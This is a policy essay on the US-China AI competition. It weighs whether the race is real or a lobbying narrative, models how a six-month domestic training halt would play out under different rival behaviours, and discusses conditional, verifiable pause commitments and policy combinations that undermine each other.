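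The Biden and Trump administrations drew opposite conclusions from the same race. Biden's officials feared that China might reach general AI first, so they restricted its supply of chips. Trump's advisers were less convinced that such AI was close, and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is an argument for selling more of it. Companies have split in the same way. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited Chinese distillation as a reason for tighter export controls, while Nvidia cites China as a reason to sell chips abroad. Because people use competition with China to argue for both policies, it can't by itself justify either. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

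AI executives and investors have put money into spreading the story. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, had already bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Both men have since expressed different fears. In November 2026, Brockman joined Altman in proposing limits on superhuman AI. Wang, now at Meta, published an essay the same month about the danger of losing control to superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Their earlier warnings could still have been sincere, since they may have changed their minds as the technology improved.

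Transformer concedes that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded two of the think tanks it says shaped Biden's policy. That makes its criticism of them more credible, but its account is better evidence of who promoted the race story than of whether that story is true.

### Why the rivalry may be real anyway

A company's warning can be correct even if the company profits from it. In 2018 Xi Jinping told senior Communist Party officials to occupy the "high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in 2025 he told them to master advanced chips. He was speaking to his own officials, so American lobbying doesn't explain his words.

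The military rivalry also doesn't depend on China wanting general AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. Transformer points out that the Chinese government's AI Plus plan doesn't mention general AI, and that its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weak evidence about whether China will use AI for hacking, targeting or surveillance, for which today's models are already useful.

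Losing the race could endanger a state, because a rival with much better hacking agents might read its military plans or cut off its electricity before it could catch up. Some political scientists also argue that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. People who want to preserve the American lead for these reasons needn't oppose talks with China. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* value safety talks partly because they reveal what Beijing can do and where it is vulnerable.

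Several kinds of evidence could help separate a real threat from a merely useful story.

| What to look for | What would point to a real threat | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Chinese chips | Beijing gathers them into one or two state projects | Transformer finds no concerted move to do so |
| Military use | Chinese forces rely on frontier models for attacks or command | the army wants faster decisions, but outsiders can't see how much it relies on such models |
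| Progress without copying | Chinese models improve as fast after American firms block distillation | officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree |
| Cost to the speaker | people who warn of China also back measures that hurt their own business | it varies by company and by measure |

The first three rows are about China, and the last is about whom to believe while the first three remain uncertain. A chip seller that cites China to argue for more chip sales gives up nothing. Anthropic gave up some revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025, although the export controls it supports also hold back its competitors.

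Even a real threat justifies only the measures that reduce it. OpenAI could be right about Chinese ambitions and still be wrong to conclude that American authors should lose some copyright protection.

### A six-month halt, worked through

Suppose a government wants its developers to halt all training runs above 10²⁶ operations for six months. If the rival country is four months behind and keeps its pace, it draws level after four months and is two months ahead by the end. If it is eight months behind, the leader is still two months ahead at the end. In general, the remaining lead in months is the starting lead minus 6 × the rival's speed, where 1 is the rival's normal speed.

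The result changes if the rival learns mostly by copying. Suppose copying accounts for two-thirds of its speed, so without it the rival would move at a third of its normal pace. During a halt, the rival can still copy the models the leader has already released, so it slows down only once it catches up with them. If the leader also cuts off access from the first day, the rival makes only two months' progress in the six months. That is a best case, because published methods and downloaded weights remain available.

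The table also includes a case where new supply limits slow the rival by a third and a case where the rival halts too. It gives leads in months of the rival's normal progress.

| What the rival does during the halt | Starting lead of 4 months | Starting lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | rival 2 months ahead | 2 months left |
| Copies models that are still available | rival about 3 weeks ahead | 2 months left |
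| Loses access to the leader's models | 2 months left | 6 months left |
| Slows by a third for lack of chips | level | 4 months left |
| Halts two months late | 2 months left | 6 months left |
| Halts on the same day | 4 months left | 8 months left |

The starting lead also determines how much safety the halt provides. If the lead is four months and the rival keeps its pace, the world's most capable model stops improving for only four months, because the rival then overtakes the leader. With an eight-month lead, that pause lasts for the full six months of the halt. Published estimates of the gap range from roughly four to eight months, so a government couldn't be sure which column applied to it.

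Supply limits have to start early because they take effect slowly. A ban on new sales does little within six months to slow a developer that already has its chips. The rival's normal pace already reflects existing export controls, so only new ones would slow it further.

The table is pessimistic in assuming that the leader learns nothing during the halt. The leader's developers could still improve algorithms and test existing models, and they might recover part of the lead when training resumed. That would also make the restart more sudden.

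### Which steps come first

Some steps need nobody's consent, others have to bind every domestic developer at once, and the rest depend on the other state.

| Situation | Can begin alone | Needs all domestic developers | Needs the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 8 months, rival keeps its pace | better estimates of the gap, protection of model weights | the six-month halt | any extension |
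| Lead of 4 months, rival keeps its pace | the same, and an offer to negotiate | a first halt of a month or so | the remaining months |
| Rival mostly copies | blocking suspicious accounts | common limits on access, then the halt | little at first |
| New supply limits slow the rival | export rules, many months ahead | the halt, once the shortage has begun to bite | cooperation from allied suppliers |
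| Rival is willing to halt | a count of the country's own chips | a law that authorises the halt and admits inspectors | a common starting date and mutual checks |

In the long-lead case, the government should confirm the gap before taking any step with serious downsides, because published estimates differ by more than a two-month margin. The government could start with a three-month halt and extend it only if new tests show that the rival isn't catching up faster than expected.

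In the short-lead case, a unilateral six-month halt is hard to defend. A one-month halt would reduce the lead by at most one month and would show the other government that Washington can stop its own companies.

If the rival advances mainly by copying, the order of the measures matters most. Limits on access have to cover every leading developer and take effect before the halt. If the halt came first, the rival could spend the months of the halt copying the best models available.

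Even if the rival is willing to halt, domestic law has to come early, because a president who can't legally stop OpenAI from training a model can't credibly promise Beijing that the company will stop. Licensing rules, compute records and outside audits therefore help make an agreement between states possible, even though they affect only domestic firms at first. They also take a long time to set up, which is a reason to start before knowing whether Beijing will agree.

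### "We stop if they verifiably stop"

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to do something if others do it too. It suits a competitor that would accept a slowdown but fears being the only one to slow down. As Axios put it, no single laboratory is in a position to "pull the brake alone". If the rival refuses, the competitor that made the promise gives up nothing, and voters and allies can see which side was unwilling.

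States have made such promises before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that his country would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and within two months the three governments had signed a treaty banning such tests. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a training run is much harder to detect.

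The weak point is the word "verifiably", because unless both sides agree in advance what counts as proof, either can call the other's evidence inadequate and carry on. Two conditional promises can also deadlock. If Washington promises to stop once Beijing has stopped, and Beijing promises the same in return, neither ever has to stop. A usable commitment therefore has to name a common starting date, the evidence each side will provide, and someone to judge that evidence.

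When cheating is slow to detect, a country that halts can lose much of its lead, even if the promise is well drafted. Suppose the United States has a lead of four months. It halts for one month as a first step, then extends the halt because China says it has halted too. If China is cheating at full speed and the United States needs two more months to find out, it loses three months and still has one left. If it needs four more months, it loses five and ends up a month behind. A government can use this calculation to decide how much to risk on trust, provided it has a realistic estimate of how quickly its own inspectors would detect cheating.

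Firms that promise to pause if their competitors do should choose carefully which competitors to include. If OpenAI promises to pause once every frontier developer in the world does, a single laboratory in Hangzhou can keep the promise from taking effect. The condition is easier to meet if it covers only American competitors, which leaves the government to deal with foreign ones. Competing firms would still need antitrust protection before they exchanged such promises.

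### Combinations that defeat themselves

An antitrust exemption that lets firms agree to slow AI development can fail if nobody checks that they comply. If the firms trained in secret anyway, the public would face any harms critics fear from a cartel without getting slower development. Outside evaluators could watch for both secret training and coordination on prices or customers.

Tighter chip limits can make a country less willing to accept inspections. Inspectors need to know how many chips a country has and where they are, and export-control officials could use the same information to find smuggled chips and close loopholes. As long as Washington keeps adding restrictions, Beijing has a strong reason to hide its chips from both. Negotiators could reduce the problem by offering to relax some limits in exchange for access, or by promising not to use inspection records to enforce export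 controls. That promise would be hard to believe unless an independent body held the records.

The US came close to this mistake in November 2026. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented computing just as Trump set off to meet Xi, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China* expected the rule to overshadow the talks. One of them, George Chen of The Asia Group, said Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment". The presidents still met and discussed AI, but Washington wasn't asking to inspect Chinese data centres, which would have required far more trust than talks did.

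A domestic halt can also fail if developers keep releasing the weights of their best models. Foreign developers would get current frontier models without having to train them, while American developers stood still. A government that wants a halt should therefore also ask developers to delay such releases, at least for models near the limit. The delay would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on open models, including those who study safety.

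Public support for data centres can work against a cap on training runs. If a government gives the leading firms land and electricity while it limits their training, it helps them stockpile chips and gives them more reason to lobby against the cap. A government that offers this support to compete with other states could instead attach conditions that restrain the race between companies. For example, it could give land only to companies that admit evaluators and keep records of how they use their chips.
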